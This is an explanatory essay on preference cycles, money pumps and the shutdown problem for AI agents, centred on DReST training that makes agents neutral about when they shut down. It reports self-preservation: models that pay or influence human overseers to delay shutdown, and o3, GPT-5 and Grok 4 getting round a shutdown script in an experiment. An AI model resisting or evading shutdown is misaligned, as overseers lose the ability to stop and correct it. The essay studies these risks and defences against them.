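A developer who finds a cycle in a model's answers may want to remove it before anyone learns to profit from it. The obvious tool is more training, but training rewards choices, so it directly affects a preference only when a choice depends on it. If nobody offers the model a particular trade during training, it is never rewarded for accepting or refusing that trade, and its response will depend on how it generalises from the choices it did face.

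Suppose a developer trains models to choose between the candidate's three contracts, rewarding them for choosing A over B and B over C but never offering C against A. One model learns to score each contract, and would choose A over C. Another learns to choose the contract with the higher rank unless the salaries differ by at least $1,000, and would choose C over A, as the candidate does. Both earn full reward, and further training on the same two pairs could not distinguish them.

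Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar took an extreme view of this freedom in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assumed, roughly, that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function under which its behaviour in training was optimal. The agent then faces a new situation, where one action shuts it down and others lead to states it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those other states gives a new function that fits the training equally well, but a patient enough agent that follows it will stay on. With nine such states, nine functions favour staying on for every one that favours shutdown, so the chance that the agent shuts down is at most one in ten.

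Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption. He argues that models learn to recognise features of situations, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. This describes current models much better, and it should hold for trades too. But a model's faults also generalise to new situations. The model with the candidate's rule would apply it to contracts it had never seen, and would form new cycles among some of them.

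### Three ways to prevent the loss

The developer can train the model until its choices fit a single ranking. Or it can leave the cyclic preferences in place and add a protective rule, such as refusing any trade that would return the model to its original holdings but with less money. It can also limit the model's exposure to harmful offers by approving sellers in advance or capping daily spending.

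A spending cap is easy to add and works whatever the model prefers, but it only limits the loss, and it also blocks some legitimate purchases. A protective rule needs a record of past trades, which a model that starts every conversation afresh doesn't have. If the model has cyclic preferences, the rule will also make it choose against one of them. Gustafsson would call that irrational, but a developer who only wants to stop the losses need not care. Removing the cycle takes more work, but then no series of offers can exploit it, and the model doesn't have to remember past trades.

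### Rare flaws and people who look for them

The case for removing a flaw is strongest when a model deals with many people. Suppose a flaw costs the model's owner $20 and appears in one conversation per million. A developer who tested a million conversations would have about a 37 per cent chance of missing it. In a billion conversations after release, it would appear about 1,000 times and cost $20,000. But that is two thousandths of a cent per conversation, so an expensive repair might not be worthwhile.

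This estimate assumes that nobody triggers the flaw on purpose. If a conversation costs one cent to run, an exploiter could run a million for $10,000 and expect to find the flaw about once. The exploiter could then trigger it at will and recover the cost of the search after 500 more conversations. Another 100,000 would bring in $2 million. The rate at which a flaw appears in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to the loss once somebody has a reason to look for it. Monitoring still helps, because the exploiter loses money if the developer blocks the trades before the exploiter recovers the cost of the search.

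The developer can also search for preference cycles first and train the model on those it finds, so that training covers trades it would ordinarily never include. But an exploiter needs only one cycle that the developer missed. And if the training penalises only completed pumps, the model may learn to recognise pumps and avoid them while keeping its cyclic preferences, like the wary trader.

### What a penalty on cycles does to gaps

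To avoid this, the developer could directly penalise the model whenever three of its answers form a cycle. There are eight ways to answer the three pairwise questions about three options, and six of them form a ranking. The penalty doesn't favour any of the six, so a model could avoid it by ranking everything alphabetically. A developer who wants a particular ranking has to reward that ranking as well.

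The penalty also has a side effect on preferential gaps. Take the model that always prefers more money to less but picks at random between a car and any sum near $3,000. Say it chooses the car over $3,000 with probability p, and over $3,100 with probability q, in separate conversations. Its answers form a loop when it takes $3,000 over the car but the car over $3,100, which happens with probability

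(1 − p)q.

At p = q = ½, the model incurs the penalty a quarter of the time. It can avoid the penalty only if p = 1 or q = 0. If the developer tests every pair of sums in this way, a model that avoids every penalty can choose randomly at one sum at most. It must always take the car over any smaller sum and always take any larger sum over the car. It then behaves like an agent that is indifferent at a single price, so the gap disappears.

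A developer who wanted to keep the gap could let the model answer that it has no preference, without penalising that answer. Some researchers hope to create much larger gaps, because they think complete preferences make AI agents hard to turn off.

### Why complete preferences make shutdown difficult

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that pursues its goals competently but doesn't resist when people turn it off. Nate Soares and colleagues proved in 2015 that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions often have an incentive to cause or prevent their own shutdown, and Thornley proved a related theorem in 2024.

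An agent that maximises expected utility shows the problem most simply. If it does nothing, someone will press its off button with probability g. It can interfere and lower that probability to f. Let U be what it expects if nobody presses the button and P what it expects if somebody does. By interfering, it raises its expected utility by

(g − f)(u(U) − u(P)).

This amount is positive whenever the agent prefers U to P, so the agent will interfere if the cost is less than that. If it prefers P, it has a reason to press the button itself. It will leave the button alone for free only if the two prospects are exactly equal, and adding one coin to either would end its neutrality.

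*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) points out that both theorems assume complete preferences. If an agent instead has a preferential gap between U and P, adding a coin to one need not make the agent prefer it to the other.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters until it shuts down, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent may prefer ten coins to five if shutdown comes at the same time in both cases. But it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however many coins each contains. This differs from the gap between the apple and the orange, which enough money would close.

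Thornley uses "preference" only as shorthand for behaviour. An agent prefers one trajectory to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

This may suggest that the agent would toss a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues answer that a deployed agent will rarely be able to choose the length of its trajectory outright. Its actions will only change the odds of stopping early or late, and it will usually have to give something up to change them. They expect a competent agent not to do this when it has no preference between the outcomes, just as someone happy to let a coin decide would not pay to bias it. They call this neutrality. For example, suppose an agent that likes coins has these two options.

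| | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 5 coins (90% likely) | 10 coins (10% likely) | 5.5 coins |
| Resist shutdown | 4 coins (10% likely) | 9 coins (90% likely) | 8.5 coins |

An agent that maximises its average number of coins will resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for early and late shutdown. Allowing shutdown gives it 5 coins instead of 4 if shutdown comes early, and 10 instead of 9 if it comes late, so it allows shutdown.

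Neutrality does not follow from the gaps alone. Suppose a set of utility functions represents the gaps, as it did for the shopper with the fruit. Some functions in this agent's set give a large bonus to long trajectories, and so rank resisting higher. Because the functions do not all rank the two rows of the table the same way, the agent has no preference between them and might resist. Thornley's argument therefore also depends on the premise about biasing coins. The premise is plausible, but whether trained agents behave this way is an empirical question.

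### Training gaps into simple agents

Thornley and colleagues began with small grids. In their main example, the agent has four steps to collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown by four more steps. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 if it doesn't press the button and 3 if it does. An agent with an ordinary reward for coins learns to press the button.

To create a gap, they had the agent play the same grid many times without being able to tell one round from another, and reduced the reward for lengths it had already chosen often. In round i, the reward for a coin of value c is

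λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could have collected at that length. They call this scheme DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long trajectory in all of the first 20 rounds would get about 35 per cent of the usual reward for choosing it again, and about 287 per cent for choosing the short one. It can't alternate on purpose, because it doesn't know which round it is in. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as it can at whichever length it has chosen.

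They scored the agents on two measures. Usefulness is the expected share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Neutrality, as a score, is the entropy of its choice of length:

−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability of length l. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. They trained ten agents with each reward for 131,072 rounds. The ordinary agents averaged 0.94 for usefulness and 0.20 for neutrality, and the DReST agents 0.90 and 0.99. The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the others.

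Dividing by m makes the two lengths equally rewarding, but the developer of a more capable agent may not know m. In another grid, Thornley and colleagues left out the division and varied one coin's value from 0.01 to 100 times the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. A score of 0.5 is weak neutrality, since an agent can reach it while choosing one length 89 per cent of the time.

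These agents learned a separate table of choices for each grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) instead trained neural networks with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested the networks on unseen grids.

| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
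| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

Cullen and colleagues had not expected the DReST agents to be more useful than the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, but their performance fell more on new ones. The researchers suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

### Training gaps into language models

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the same choice. On 1,000 new prompts, the version trained with an ordinary reward always took the best long trajectory. The version trained with DReST took the best long trajectory 436 times and the best short one 564 times.

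The models then received 100 prompts with a chance to influence a human overseer and so make a longer trajectory more likely. Influencing the overseer gave a higher expected reward but a lower reward at each trajectory length. The ordinary model did it 91 per cent of the time and the DReST model 47 per cent. A neutral agent would never do it. Since 47 per cent is close to chance, the training might only have made the model answer at random.

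A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* answers this objection by using larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained each model on 2,048 prompts offering a good and a bad trajectory of each length. On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, the average probability of choosing a long trajectory fell from 99.5 to 48.7 per cent for Qwen and from 78.9 to 50.2 per cent for Llama. Another 500 prompts let the models pay to make a longer trajectory more likely, an option they never had in training.

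| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

Random answers alone would have brought both averages close to 50 per cent, but Qwen's fell well past that level and Llama's moved further away from it. This is evidence that the training generalised from choices between fixed lengths to choices about the odds. But the comparison is with the same models before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what an equal amount of fine-tuning with an ordinary reward would have done.

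How reassuring the result is also depends on how a developer uses the model. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it will almost never pay to influence shutdown on prompts like these. If it samples answers according to their probabilities, Qwen will still pay about three times in ten, which is far too often for a safeguard.

The two models also generalised differently. The researchers wrote 200 prompts on which influencing shutdown would improve the score at every length, so even a neutral agent would do it. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown on these prompts, but Llama had become reluctant. Although the models scored almost identically on the kind of choice they had trained on, Llama seems to have learned something closer to leaving shutdown alone regardless of the effect on its score. This mistake may be harmless in an agent that people want to be able to turn off, but it was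 not detectable from Llama's training reward.

### Whether an exploiter could pump such an agent

Gaps that no improvement can close expose an unprotected agent to unusually large losses. Let A be a short trajectory with 5 coins, A− the same trajectory with 4, and B a long one with 10. The agent can take A, or go on to a choice between A− and B. If it chooses at random both times, it has a one-in-four chance of ending up with A−. The exploiter could take all five coins instead of one, because the agent also has no preference between B and a short trajectory with no coins. The person with the apple would refuse to trade long before losing that much.

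DReST training could teach the agent to protect itself if the training included this whole series of choices. An agent that ended up with A− would get only four-fifths of the reward for the best short trajectory. The best policy is to take A half the time, and the other half to go on and always take B. This policy is what Thornley's rule for agents with gaps requires, and it leaves the gap in place. The experiments measured coins and choices about shutdown, so they don't show whether agents would learn this policy in practice.

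Thornley argues that an agent that can stick to a plan doesn't need to fill its preference gaps to avoid money pumps. Further training is a more serious threat to the gaps. The neural networks trained with an ordinary reward for coins had a neutrality of zero, so an agent given ordinary training after DReST would presumably start to prefer whichever trajectory length earned more reward. A penalty on cycles would also weaken the gaps, because it would punish some of the random choices that DReST rewards. A developer who wanted both the penalty and the gaps would have to apply the penalty only to choices between trajectories of the same length, where the agent is supposed to have a consistent ranking.

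### What the gaps cost

Thorstad objects that an agent with these gaps will often do worse at its job. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this, because it compares an agent only with others that chose the same length. Suppose a short trajectory can earn one coin and a long one 100. An agent that chooses each half the time and always collects what it can has perfect usefulness, but averages 50.5 coins when it could have had 100. The loss can be larger with more lengths to choose from. If the agent chooses equally often among ten lengths and only one earns any coins, it loses 90 per cent of what it could have had.

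Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't use "useful" in its ordinary sense. According to Thornley, a deployed agent would maximise expected utility as if it could not change the odds of stopping at each length, so it would not choose at random between doing a job and stopping early. But it might still neglect to keep itself running. For example, a warehouse robot may have to spend a minute recharging to work for another eight hours. If it is neutral, it won't give up a minute's work to make a longer shift more likely. Its developer could fix this by training it to prefer, at every length, trajectories in which it recharges when told to, but would have to think of every such case in advance.

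Whether that drawback is acceptable depends partly on how hard it is to make agents accept shutdown in other ways. Thorstad thinks the theorems leave out the effect of asking an agent to stop. For example, his dog would rather eat what it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about what people want may likewise prefer to keep working until they ask it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request is also evidence that something is going wrong. He discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three models from 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round a shutdown script between 88 and 95 per cent of the time to finish a list of maths problems. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

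Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality as a second line of defence, for agents that don't care enough about what people want. They suggest that it may be easier to instil than good values, because it is a simple condition and developers can easily observe how long a trajectory was. That comparison is untested. Neutrality is also an incomplete defence, since it rules out only resistance that requires the agent to give something up. A reply posted under *Towards shutdownable agents* accepts that a neutral agent would create other agents to work for it if that helped enough at every trajectory length, and that some of those might resist shutdown. According to the reply, exact copies would be neutral too, and the original agent would not sacrifice anything to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice.

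Coin grids and multiple-choice prompts don't much resemble the work that AI agents now do. *ShutdownMod* (2026), with Thornley as a corresponding author, describes a way to test agents on more realistic tasks. The test inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent's work and lets the agent check the request's signature before deciding whether to stop. An agent that carries on after checking can't have mistaken the request for an intruder's, so comparing ordinary and DReST agents on such tests would give better evidence of whether the gaps make a difference.
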